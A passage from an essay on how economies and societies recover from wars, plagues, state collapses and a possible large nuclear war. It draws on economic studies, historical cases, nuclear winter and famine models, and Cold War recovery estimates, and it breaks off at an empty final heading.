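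The credit explanation only partly fits the difference between rich and poor countries. Investment fell by 19% in the poorer half of the sample and by 2.9% in the richer half, where firms can usually borrow more easily, but output fell by similar amounts in both. If scarce credit were the main reason for lost output, the richer countries should have lost less. Benmelech and Monteiro point to worsening trade balances in the richer countries, so credit is probably one cause among several.

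The IMF team similarly found that capital and productivity did not clearly rebound after conflicts ended, although employment recovered as soldiers returned to civilian work and refugees came home. The team then matched firms in 53 countries to battles within 20 kilometres. Surviving firms hired a few more workers once the fighting stopped, but their capital remained depressed, and firms with weak finances had the most trouble rebuilding.

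Economists disagree about productivity, meaning how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Chupilkin and Kóczán found that it recovered about five years after a war, although they also blame low productivity for the slower recoveries from civil wars. Monteiro (2025), in *Discussion of "The Price of War"*, reads Federle and colleagues' estimates as showing a full recovery of productivity within five years of the outbreak. Monteiro then used a standard formula to work out what was still missing after eight years:

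change in output = change in productivity + α × change in capital + (1 − α) × change in labour

Here α is the weight of capital in production. Output is down 5%, productivity is back to normal and capital is down about 5%. Labour must therefore also be down 5%, whatever the value of α. But the population is only about 0.1% smaller, and few of the extra soldiers are still serving. Monteiro suggests that some people have stopped working, that skilled people have left the country, or that children have missed schooling. The labour figure is what remains after subtracting everything else, so it includes any errors in the other estimates. If it is right, a headcount would miss most of the loss in labour.

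Foreign aid can replace some of the missing savings and credit, but it seems to matter least where recovery has been most impressive. Kugler and colleagues conclude that aid made little difference to the most developed countries, which would have caught up anyway. It can start a recovery in less developed countries, but in the least developed it works only if it is massive and sustained. This makes it harder to credit the revival of Germany and Japan mainly to American money. Their people's surviving industrial skills and organisation were probably more important.

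Even so, almost all of these countries could buy from others whose economies still worked. Federle and colleagues found that a war of average intensity reduces output by about 2% in countries that trade heavily with the war site, while countries that trade little with it and don't border it are largely unaffected. After the world wars, when much of Europe was in ruins, the United States still had an intact industrial economy. Few modern economies have had to rebuild with no undamaged supplier anywhere.

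### Courts, elections and the press

Federle and colleagues also found that media freedom, judicial independence and the fairness of elections declined in countries where the fighting took place, as did a broader measure of institutional quality. In a war of average intensity, the declines in media freedom and judicial independence were only a few per cent, but they persisted over the eight years the study covers. Countries that fought abroad also lost some media freedom, but their other institutions were largely unharmed.

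Some scholars have argued that wars build stronger states because governments that need money and soldiers learn to tax and administer better. The EBRD found that this can happen, but that real improvement in political and economic institutions after a war is rare. West Germany and Japan are well-known exceptions, and occupying armies oversaw much of the change in both countries.

These results matter for the long term in a way the output figures do not, because people need a free press, fair elections and independent courts to notice when their society is going wrong and correct it. A country could return to its old growth path after 12 years with its judges still taking orders from the government. Eight years is too short a period to tell whether such damage is permanent, and foreign examples and pressure can push individual countries back towards freer institutions.

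### How cities can recover when countries fall behind

The evidence on countries appears to contradict the evidence on cities, and Benmelech and Monteiro treat it that way. They suggest that the famous rapid recoveries were unusual, and that wars in a broader sample often leave lasting damage. That explains part of the difference, but the studies also measure different things.

| Study | Years counted from | Compared with | Result |
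|---|---|---|---|
| Organski and Kugler | end of the war | the country's own pre-war path | losers catch up after 15 to 20 years |
| Federle and colleagues | outbreak | the country's own trend | output 5% down after 8 years, level with trend after about 12 |
| Benmelech and Monteiro | outbreak | peaceful countries in the same region | output 16% down after 10 years |
| Balima and colleagues | outbreak | countries without conflict | output 11% down after 10 years |
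| Chupilkin and Kóczán | end of the war | a blend of similar peaceful countries | income per head about 10 points down after 5 years for civil wars, 2 for interstate wars |
| EBRD | end of the war | a blend of similar peaceful countries | income per head still behind after 25 years in almost half of cases |

Most of the city studies tracked each city's share of the national population, which does not show a loss spread across the whole country. A city study can therefore report a complete recovery where a national study reports a 10% loss, and both can be correct.

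All of the national studies in the table test for recovery to trend, or to what similar countries achieved. Recovery to the prewar level is much easier. An economy that would have grown by 3% a year in peacetime would have been 34% larger after ten years. If a war leaves it 16% below that path, the average loss that Benmelech and Monteiro describe as showing no recovery, it is still about 13% larger than when the war began. With that loss, any country that would have grown by more than about 1.8% a year in peacetime passes its prewar level within the decade.

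The countries also differ. Japan and West Germany were industrial states whose war ended decisively, and afterwards they had secure peace, working governments and access to foreign markets. A typical country in the recent studies was poorer, fought a civil war on its own soil, and had a good chance of fighting another. Poor countries can still recover locally, as Vietnam's bombed districts did, but those districts had 27 years of peace to catch up before Miguel and Roland's final measurements.

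For ranking catastrophes, the size of these shortfalls matters more than how long they last. An economy that grows by 2% a year and is permanently 10% below its old path reaches each level of income about five years late. At the same growth rate, the 18% loss from civil wars amounts to a delay of about ten years. People suffer greatly during such a delay, but their country still has an industrial economy and can keep growing, so a persistent shortfall of this size is not a failure to recover civilisation.

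A permanent fall in the growth rate would be more serious, because the gap would widen every year. Chupilkin and Kóczán found significantly slower growth in about 11% of countries that had fought on their own territory. But some of these results would be expected by chance, and five years is too short to call a slowdown permanent.

None of these averages can simply be scaled up to a much larger war. In Federle and colleagues' main estimates, lost output rises in direct proportion to casualties. If casualties of 2% of the population reduced output by 10%, casualties of 20% would reduce it by 100%, which is implausible because survivors would at least grow food. Federle and colleagues obtained similar results when they treated every war with casualties above 10% as if the figure were exactly 10%. Their estimates therefore do not depend on the most extreme wars, and for the same reason they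 provide little evidence about how a country recovers from one.

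## Have societies recovered after losing much of their population or their state?

The average war in the studies of national economies caused casualties equal to about 2% of the population. Much older disasters were closer in severity to a global catastrophe, but are far less well documented. Plague killed around 40% of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the Americas may have lost 90% of their people after 1492. Whole states disappeared in the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC and in western Europe in the fifth century AD.

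### The Black Death

Ships from the Crimea brought plague to Messina, in Sicily, in October 1347, and within five years it had spread across Europe. *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) used death rates that earlier scholars had estimated from parish registers, wills, tax rolls and chronicles. The average for 274 places was 39%, and towns fared no worse than the countryside.

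The three economists then followed 165 cities, home to about 60% of western Europe's urban population, to see how long the worst-hit ones took to catch up with the rest. Their method resembles the one Davis and Weinstein used for Japan:

population growth since 1300 = α + β × death rate

A β of −1 means that each extra percentage point of plague deaths still reduces a city's population by a full percentage point. The estimate for 1400 was −0.87, statistically indistinguishable from −1, so fifty years after the plague the harder-hit cities had caught up with the others little or not at all. The estimate was −0.28 for 1500 and indistinguishable from zero for 1600. In Japan, the more heavily bombed cities caught up with the others in less than 20 years.

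Any loss that all the cities shared goes into α, so β again measures only relative recovery. But economists have also estimated Europe's total population after the Black Death, and Jedwab and colleagues date its return to the pre-plague level to about 1600, some 250 years later. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2020), the same economists' review of the wider literature, attributes part of the delay to recurring plague. In many parts of Europe, the population kept falling until about 1450. England had around 5 million people in 1300 and only about 3 million in 1500.

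Some cities recovered much better than others. London may have replaced most of its dead during the 1350s, while Florence needed centuries. Winchester fell from between 5,000 and 8,000 inhabitants before the plague to 3,000 in 1377 and did not recover. Migration made most of the difference, as it did in Hiroshima. People moved to places with good farmland, a coast or river, or a junction of Roman roads, which were by then about a thousand years old.

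The plague left buildings, tools, livestock and roads untouched. Death rates differed little by age, sex or class, so the survivors had roughly the same mix of skills as before. The first years were chaotic, with crops rotting in the fields, and real wages in England fell by about 20%. But courts, universities and trades carried on, and labourers in much of Europe eventually earned more than their grandparents had. Europe was also able to make new things before its population recovered. Johannes Gutenberg printed his Bible in the 1450s, when the population was still near its lowest point.

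The disaster may also have been patchier than an average suggests. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, looked for its effects in pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 countries. If half of the farm workers in a region died, the survivors should have grown less grain, and shrubs should have taken over abandoned fields within five to ten years. Some regions, such as central Italy, show this pattern clearly, but in Poland grain-growing expanded. Pollen is only an indirect guide to deaths, but these results make it hard to believe that half the population died everywhere. They also mean that the worst-hit regions had neighbours in much better condition.

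### The Americas after 1492

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Europeans arrived, so every estimate depends on indirect evidence such as tribute lists, army sizes and the remains of houses. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combined 119 regional estimates in every possible way. Its central figure for 1492 is 60.5 million, and half of the combinations fall between 44.8 and 78.2 million. Other published totals range from about 8 million to more than 100 million. The lowest come from early and mid-twentieth-century scholars who relied on colonial censuses, which began only after the epidemics did.

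"Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after ..." estimates that 90% of the Indigenous population was gone a century after Europeans arrived, leaving about 6 million people. Two datasets that climate modellers have used start from a population of about 41 million and imply smaller losses, of 65% and 76%. Even a 65% loss is well above the toll of the Black Death. Survivors abandoned some 56 million hectares of farmland, an area about the size of France.

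Genetic data also point to a huge loss. Geneticists can estimate a group's "effective population", which reflects how many people passed on their genes and is much smaller than a headcount. According to *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives*, effective population fell by an average of 90% over the last 20 generations, with declines ranging from 59% on the Pacific coast to more than 99% in some Mexican groups.

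Mexico did not regain its pre-conquest population until the twentieth century, after three major epidemics in the sixteenth. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, estimate that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in 1519 and 1520. An epidemic that began in 1545 killed up to 80% of the native population, and another in 1576 killed about half of those who were left. They think the later two may have been local fevers carried by rodents, and that a severe drought made them worse. The colonists also made them worse by working native labourers to exhaustion and feeding them badly.

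That recovery was only in population, took about 400 years, and happened in a different society. Mexicans today descend mainly from peoples of the Americas, western Europe and West Africa, according to *Mexican Biobank advances population and medical genomics of diverse ancestries*. Native peoples survived, and millions still speak Nahuatl, Maya and Quechua. But the Aztec and Inca states never returned. Spain ruled their former subjects for about three centuries, and new republics followed. Mexico's population recovered even though the societies that Spain conquered never regained control of their own future.

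In Mexico and Peru, the epidemics and the conquest arrived together, so the Americas provide little evidence about how a society recovers from losing 90% of its population when it is left alone. Europe faced no such conquest after the plague, and its kings, landowners and town councils mostly kept their positions.

### Greece after the palaces and the West after Rome

Around 1200 BC, fire destroyed most of the palaces of Mycenaean Greece, and the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey broke up. Scholars still argue over how much to blame drought, earthquakes, invaders or the breakdown of trade. Egypt, Assyria and the Phoenician ports on the coast of modern Lebanon survived but were weakened. Archaeologists have found far fewer Greek settlements from the next two centuries. Many infer that the population fell by half or more, although poor villages are hard to find and to date.

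The loss of writing is easier to establish. Palace officials had kept their accounts in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek. The handwriting on tablets from the palace at Pylos suggests that it had only a few dozen scribes. Once the palaces had gone, nobody needed the accounts, and mainland Greeks seem to have written nothing for about 400 years. They never recovered Linear B, which nobody could read again until 1952. In the eighth century BC they borrowed the Phoenician alphabet and adapted it to write vowels. The new alphabet was much easier to learn, and eventually far more Greeks could read than under the palaces.

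The western Roman Empire declined more slowly. *Plague and Lethal Epidemics in the Preindustrial World* gives death rates of 10% to 30% for the epidemic of the 160s and 170s and 15% to 25% for that of the 250s and 260s. The countryside had long been losing people when imperial power failed. The last western emperor lost the throne in 476. In the 540s, plague killed perhaps another 25% to 50% of people around the Mediterranean.

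Historians often put the population of the city of Rome at around a million at its height. By the end of the sixth century it had probably fallen to some tens of thousands, and it did not reach a million again until the 1930s. Rome is an extreme case, because it had grown so large by importing grain from conquered provinces. On common estimates, Europe as a whole had regained its Roman-era population by about the eleventh century.

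Trade also shrank. Divers and archaeologists have found many more Mediterranean shipwrecks from the first centuries BC and AD than from the seventh century AD. Part of the difference may come from a switch from clay jars, which survive and make wrecks easier to find, to wooden barrels, which rot. Britain lost more than most provinces. Within a few decades of the end of Roman rule, people there had largely stopped using coins, making pots on a wheel and building in mortared stone. Southern Britain had been better off in some of these respects before the Romans came than it was after their rule ended.

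### Thirty thousand years of downturns

Famous collapses are a small and unrepresentative sample. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by applying one method to 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over as much as 30,000 years. They estimated population from radiocarbon dates at archaeological sites. More people generally leave more remains, so the number of dated finds from a period roughly indicates how many people lived there.

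For each region, they fitted a curve of steady growth to the index. They counted a downturn whenever the index dropped below the range that the curve allowed, and found 154 of them. They then scored each one with two formulas, in which *b* is the index at the start of the downturn, *x* its lowest value and *e* its value at the end:

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

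Suppose the index falls from 100 to 60 and then climbs to 90. Resistance is 0.43, where 1 means the index did not fall at all. Resilience is 0.60, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means a return to the starting level. A population that ends far above its starting level gets a low score for resilience, but this was uncommon.

The median resilience was 0.64, which means that a population that ended below its old level had made up about 78% of the drop. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 downturns lasted more than 500. In 86% of cases the index was still lower at the end than at the start, often because another downturn interrupted the recovery. Partial recovery over about a century was therefore normal, and full recovery was much less common.

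Riris and colleagues also found that populations with more frequent downturns resisted and recovered from them better. They suggest that survivors learned from each crisis and passed on what worked. But part of the result may come from how the study measured frequency. It divided a downturn's place in its region's sequence (first, second, third and so on) by how long that downturn lasted. Shorter downturns therefore get higher frequency scores, and they are likely to be shallow whether or not survivors learned anything.

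Even if the finding is right, people can only learn this way from crises that recur, and a large nuclear war would be the first of its kind. The radiocarbon index also cannot distinguish deaths from migration or show whether a state, a script or a craft survived.

### Why recovery took centuries

| Disaster | What people lost | Time to recover | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe | about 40% of the population | about 250 years for the population | buildings, tools, livestock, most skills and states |
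| Americas after 1492 | 65% to 90% of the population, and the Aztec and Inca states | about 400 years for Mexico's population; never for the states | crops, languages, many communities |
| Mycenaean Greece | palaces, writing, perhaps half of the population | about 400 years for writing | farming, spoken Greek, village crafts |
| Western Roman Empire | the state, much long-distance trade, most of the city of Rome | about 500 years or more for Europe's population | Latin, the Church, the eastern empire |

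These societies took centuries to recover, while bombed cities took decades. Much of the gap comes from how slowly populations grew before modern medicine, though these societies also suffered deeper losses. A population that has lost 40% of its members must grow by two-thirds to replace them. That takes about 170 years at 0.3% a year, a fairly high rate for a preindustrial society. It takes about 50 years at 1%, and only 26 at 2%, roughly the world's growth rate in the 1960s. After a 90% loss, recovery at the same three rates takes about 770, 230 and 115 years.

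Europe's population took 250 years to recover from the Black Death, but a modern population that lost the same share of its people would not necessarily take as long. It might regrow much faster if survivors understood germs and could still vaccinate their children. Survivors might also choose not to have enough children for the population to regrow, since people in many countries now have too few to replace themselves. And a disaster that kept killing, as plague did, would delay the start of any regrowth.

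London's experience supports this explanation. Newcomers may have restored London's population about as fast as they restored Hiroshima's, but Europe as a whole had to wait for births to replace the people it had lost, as humanity would after a global catastrophe.

### What the neighbours had kept

A lost technique is harder to regain than a lost population if nobody nearby remembers it. The Greeks regained writing from the Phoenicians, and Britain regained masonry and glassmaking from Gaul. The eighth-century monk Bede writes that the abbot Benedict Biscop brought masons from Gaul in the 670s to build a stone church in the Roman style. Biscop then sent to Gaul for glassmakers, because nobody in Britain knew the craft, and they taught it to the English. Five centuries later, scholars in Spain translated Greek astronomy and mathematics into Latin from Arabic versions preserved and improved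 in the Islamic world.

Societies could sometimes recover without learning from neighbours. Europe after the Black Death had little to relearn, because enough people in nearly every trade had survived. Old books also helped, as monks in the West kept copying Latin works on building and farming even where few people used them. People can also reinvent things from scratch. Writing arose independently in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, so Greeks without Phoenician neighbours might still have become literate eventually. But writing came thousands of years after farming began in those regions, much longer than the 400 years Greeks went without it.

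Outsiders can also prevent a recovery, because a society that has lost most of its people depends heavily on what its stronger neighbours want from it. The Spanish came to Mexico to rule it, unlike the Phoenicians, who had come to Greece to trade.

Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, thinks a global catastrophe is unlikely to leave societies with no neighbours to help them, because it is very difficult to describe a disaster that would hit every region equally hard. Rodriguez accepts that many individual societies have collapsed and never recovered. But humanity as a whole kept going, partly because it consisted of many different groups that lived far apart and rarely failed at the same time. On this view, the less damaged regions would help the others recover, as the Phoenicians helped Greece. Recovery would then depend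 heavily on which regions those were and what they could still make for themselves.

### Did simpler societies have an easier time?

These cases may be less reassuring about industrial countries. Izdebski and colleagues point out that between 75% and 95% of the people in every region of fourteenth-century Europe lived in the countryside. Most of them grew their own food with tools that a village smith could mend, so they could carry on when the cities and trade routes failed. Most people in an industrial country cannot feed themselves, and its farms depend on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts from far away.

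Agrarian survivors also had a consolation that industrial ones would mostly lack. When land is the main source of wealth, fewer people means more land each. A formula from the economists Weil and Wilde, which Jedwab and colleagues apply to the Black Death, shows how large this effect can be. If labour and capital can substitute for land fairly easily, it simplifies to:

income per head after ÷ income per head before = [1 − φ + φ × √(population before ÷ population after)]²

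Here φ is the share of output that comes from land and other natural resources. In poor countries today it is about 30%, so halving the population would raise income per head by 26%. If φ were 5%, which is closer to the share in a rich industrial economy, the gain would be only about 4%.

The formula leaves out how a smaller population damages markets. Specialists need customers, and a region that has lost half its people may no longer support a clockmaker or a wool merchant. This happened to some extent even in the Middle Ages. After the plague, income per head rose much less than wages in England, and in Spain it fell. Spain already had plenty of land, so the survivors gained little from having more, while the loss of trade hurt them badly. An industrial economy is much more specialised and has little to gain from spare land, so it would probably fare more like Spain than England.

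The collapses of states also fit this reading. Greek farmers kept farming after the palaces burned, and the skill that vanished had been practised by a few dozen specialists working for a single employer. In Britain, the crafts that disappeared were largely those that depended on towns, coins and distant buyers. The radiocarbon data are more mixed. Riris and colleagues found that farmers and herders suffered downturns more often than several other groups, including people who lived mainly from the sea. They concluded that food production made societies more vulnerable but also, over time, better at recovering. But none of the populations they studied was nearly as complex as a modern economy.

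Specialists on collapse disagree about how fragile that complexity is. According to Rodriguez, some of them, including Lewis Dartnell, author of *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding after a catastrophe, think civilisation would probably collapse if half of humanity died, even with every building intact. They point out that modern supply systems give up slack for efficiency, which leaves them less able to absorb a large shock. Rodriguez is more optimistic and expects four billion survivors would keep food, water and power systems running in at least some places.

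One strong reason for optimism about recovery is that a modern society is much less likely than an ancient one to lose all its written knowledge. Linear B disappeared with the small group of clerks who used it, but billions of people can now read, and there are copies of the same textbooks on every continent. A modern society could still lose the people who know how to apply that knowledge and the factories where they work.

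## What would a large nuclear war destroy that past disasters left standing?

Most of the societies that recovered could draw on help from undamaged places. Hiroshima could turn to the rest of Japan, West Germany to the United States, and the Greeks to the Phoenicians. A large nuclear war would strike many of the world's richest countries within days and might ruin harvests in countries that took no part.

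### What the bombs would hit

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 nuclear warheads in January 2025, down from a peak of around 70,000 in the 1980s. Russia and the United States owned almost 90 percent of them. Many were in storage or awaiting dismantlement, and about 3,900 were on missiles or at bomber bases.

Nuclear weapons could flatten only a small part of the world. Vasco Grilo, in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, cites an estimate that Russia could destroy about 65,000 square kilometres in a first strike, more than any other country could. That is roughly 70% of the area of Portugal, or 3.4% of the world's urban land. Retaliation would add to the total, and fires could spread beyond the blast area.

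The American raids of 1945 burned about 460 square kilometres of Japanese cities. A Russian first strike could destroy some 140 times as much. The percentage of urban land destroyed understates the loss, because planners choose targets for their importance. According to the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis, whom Grilo quotes, the American target list includes leaders, command posts and the industries that sustain a war. In one widely used scenario, 4,400 warheads hit cities and industrial areas in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain within a week, killing about 360 million people directly. Those seven countries make well over half of the world's manufactured goods.

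This could limit outside help. In the seven-country scenario, the United States, whose industry was intact in 1945, would itself be in ruins. South America, Africa, southern Asia and Australia would still have working cities, which supports Rodriguez's point that no disaster is likely to hit every region equally hard. But people there import many of their machines, medicines and spare parts from the countries that would be attacked.

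A large nuclear war would disrupt trade even for countries that were not bombed. In an ordinary war, countries that trade with the war zone can usually turn to other suppliers, but a large nuclear war would destroy many of those suppliers too. Nick Ritchie argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026) that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from any explosion, because these systems depend so closely on one another. Nobody has seen such a chain of failures from start to finish, so its size is very hard to estimate.

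Hiroshima is a poor guide to the radiation from a large nuclear war, because the bomb exploded about 600 metres up and left relatively little fallout. People could soon live in the city centre again. Warheads aimed at missile silos or bunkers would explode at or near the ground and throw up radioactive debris, much of which would land downwind within a day. By a common rule of thumb, the radiation from fallout one hour after an explosion drops by 90% by the seventh hour, 99% after two days and 99.9% after two weeks. People who could shelter for two weeks would avoid most of the dose. Longer-lived substances such as caesium-137 would keep some farmland unsafe for decades, much as unexploded bombs have done in Laos, but the worst contamination would be regional.

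### From burning cities to failed harvests

A large nuclear war could affect every country through *nuclear winter*, global cooling caused by soot from burning cities. The heat of a nuclear explosion can ignite buildings kilometres away. If enough fuel burns at once, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air carries soot upwards. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot that gets there can stay for years. Black soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which lifts the soot higher. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, the land cools quickly, and less rain falls.

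After large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, sunlight heated the smoke and raised it high into the stratosphere, where it remained for months. But that smoke contained at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less than in the smallest war that researchers usually model. The fires are good evidence that soot can keep rising once it is high up, but they provide little evidence about how much soot from a burning city would get that high.

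In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock, Owen Toon and colleagues modeled the later steps, through to famine. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, then used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries. The first five amounts correspond to wars between India and Pakistan, and the last to the seven-country war described above.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads on urban targets | Explosive yield of each (kilotons) | People killed directly | People without food at the end of the following year |
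|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

With 5 million tonnes of soot, the world's croplands cool by up to 1.5°C and the main crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years. Even that would be the largest drop since United Nations records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, croplands cool by almost 15°C at the worst point, and crop calories fall by about 90% three to four years after the war. The cold lasts more than ten years, though it is most severe in the first few.

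The last figure in the table, an estimate of more than five billion deaths, is about 80% of the 6.7 billion people in the study, which used food and population data from 2010. The last two columns overlap because Xia's team did not subtract the people the bombs had killed from those who needed food.

The largest scenario is also extreme, with 4,400 warheads hitting urban targets, more than all nuclear-armed countries together had deployed in January 2025. But a war with half as many warheads would probably produce more than half as much soot. In the table, nearly nine times as many 100-kiloton warheads produce only about three times as much soot, presumably because the extra ones fall on less crowded places.

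### How many people could the remaining food support?

The famine figures depend heavily on assumptions about what people do. Xia's team assumed that every country stops trading food, that people eat half of the grain they would have fed to livestock, and that stocks run out in the first year. In their model, each country then gives as many of its people as possible a minimum of 1,911 calories a day and gives everyone else nothing.

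The loss of trade causes much of the famine in the smaller wars, and most of it in the smallest. By the same method, stopping all international food trade in 2010, with no war or cooling, would have left about 5% of people, some 350 million, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the first row of the table, which assumes that people also eat some of the grain grown for animals.

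Xia's team estimated that, without trade, 47 million tonnes of soot would lead to 2.5 billion deaths. If countries instead shared food equally, fed all of the livestock grain to people and wasted no food at home, there would be enough for everyone. Grilo interpolates linearly between the results for 47 and 150 million tonnes and estimates that even perfect sharing would stop being enough to feed everyone at about 84 million.

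With 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, sharing food equally would be fatal, because each person would get about 1,080 calories a day, less than a resting body needs. The same food could keep about 57% of people alive at 1,911 calories each, but about 2.9 billion of the 6.7 billion would get none. Trade and thrift could save more than two billion people in this worst scenario, but billions would still starve unless farmers and engineers found new sources of food.

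Survivors might find other ways to get food. Xia's team did not model hardier crops, greenhouses, new cropland in warmer regions, or foods that need little sunlight, such as seaweed, mushrooms and sugar made from wood. Grilo points out that the world has about twice as much grazing land as cropland, so farmers have room to expand, though much of that land would be too dry or too cold. Xia's team doubted that people could make all these changes in time for the second year. The team also left out several things that would make the famine worse, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage from ultraviolet light and radioactive soil, so its figures could be wrong in either direction.

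The assumption about trade is harder to judge. Governments restricted grain exports during the food-price crises of 2007–08 and 2022, which were tiny by comparison. The United States and Russia, both major exporters, would have little left to sell. But some trade would probably survive between neighbours and allies, and countries with a surplus would have strong reasons to bargain for what they lacked.

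In the model, 150 million tonnes of soot raises Australia's production of major crops and fish to 24% above normal in the second year, mostly because cooler weather suits its wheat. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. But Australia imports most of its refined fuel, which its farmers need to plant and harvest. Both countries could also receive large numbers of refugees.

### How high would the soot rise?

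All of these estimates start with soot already in the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about how much would get there. They have mostly argued about a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), the two sides disagree about the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow. Robock, Toon and their colleagues, mostly at universities and civilian research centres, expect about 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere and serious global cooling.

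Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reached a very different answer in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They first put 5 million tonnes of soot between 9 and 13 kilometres up in a climate model and got cooling similar to that in earlier studies. They then simulated the fires, which produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the other group had assumed. But the vast majority of it stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and none of their simulations ended in a nuclear winter.

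The two groups therefore agree fairly well about what soot does once it is high enough. Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had used too little fuel and winds that were too strong, left out the heat water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, and stopped the simulations too early. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner and colleagues ran more cases with different amounts of fuel and defended the winds and the short simulations. They conceded that condensation needed more research and that their fires had not become a firestorm, but argued that a firestorm is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

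Later simulations supported the point about condensation. Smoke from firestorms rose much higher in moist air than in dry air, and the researchers concluded that dry simulations like Reisner's should not settle the matter. Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found an intermediate result in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. In their simulations, soot dimmed the sun for about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier studies.

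Whether modern cities would produce firestorms is harder to settle. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima caused one but the bombing of Nagasaki did not, and both cities had far more wooden buildings than a modern city. A finding about a hundred small bombs also doesn't transfer easily to thousands of warheads that are several times as powerful and could each ignite a much larger area. Someone could accept Reisner's result for India and Pakistan and still expect a severe winter after a war between Russia and the United States.

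Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at weapons laboratories have disagreed with those at universities since the 1980s, and suggests that the laboratories have an interest in playing the danger down. Threatening a first strike makes less sense if the smoke from a successful one would starve the attacker too. Ross also accepts that the university scientists are not politically neutral. These motives are a reason for both groups to test the same cases with shared models, but they are not evidence of how high the soot would rise.

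The US Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for an independent review, published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee, whose remit excluded fallout, ran no models of its own and largely declined to say which side was right. It found the greatest uncertainty in the first and last steps, how cities burn and how people respond. It also thought that many older studies had assumed wars too large for today's arsenals, and that countries would more plausibly use about half of their weapons than all of them. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. The committee recommended that several groups run their models on common scenarios, as climate scientists do for global warming.

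The United Nations is conducting a broader review that includes radiation. The General Assembly created a panel for it in December 2024 and expects a report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The panel's 21 members work in fields from atmospheric science to economics. They first met in September 2025 and consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026. They were still working when the peace organisation Pugwash published *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) in November. The panel's report will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988.

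### What Cold War analysts expected

Analysts studied recovery from nuclear war long before the idea of nuclear winter emerged. The best-known early attempt is *On Thermonuclear War*, which Herman Kahn published in 1960 after years at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Kahn argued that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others, and set out "tragic but distinguishable postwar states" for the United States, which then had about 180 million people.

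| Americans killed | Time for the economy to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 year |
| 5 million | 2 years |
| 10 million | 5 years |
| 20 million | 10 years |
| 40 million | 20 years |
| 80 million | 50 years |
| 160 million | 100 years |

Even in the last row, where almost nine in ten Americans die, the country recovers. Kahn was optimistic partly because he thought a war would destroy the 50 to 100 largest urban areas (the "A country"), while the small cities, towns and farms (the "B country") would survive and could rebuild the rest in about ten years. The recovery times were informed guesses, based on the assumption that the government had built shelters and stored supplies beforehand.

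In studies from the 1960s, Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, examined historical cases such as the Black Death, Russia after its revolution, and Germany and Japan after the Second World War. He concluded that people usually recover quickly from physical destruction, and that recovery fails mainly when governments cannot maintain money, property rights and markets. German industry, for example, revived strongly only after the currency reform of 1948. His conclusion is consistent with the contrast between East and West German cities and with the slow recoveries from civil wars.

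*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, was more cautious. It described recovery as a race in which survivors would try to restart production while living on stocks of food, fuel and spare parts. If production overtook consumption before the stocks ran out, the economy could grow again; otherwise it would shrink each year. This implies a threshold of damage beyond which the economy would not recover. Kahn's table has no such threshold, since each additional death only lengthens the time recovery takes.

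The 1979 report also mentions a 1975 warning from the National Academy of Sciences that a large war might do irreversible damage to the environment. Scientists did not publish the soot theory until the early 1980s, so neither Kahn nor Hirshleifer could have included it. If the more severe estimates are right, Kahn's B country would spend its first years trying to grow food in the cold, with little labour to spare for rebuilding cities. Kahn was also writing about one country, so his table cannot show what happens when the nations that might have sold that country machinery are in the same condition.

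### Could such a war kill everyone?

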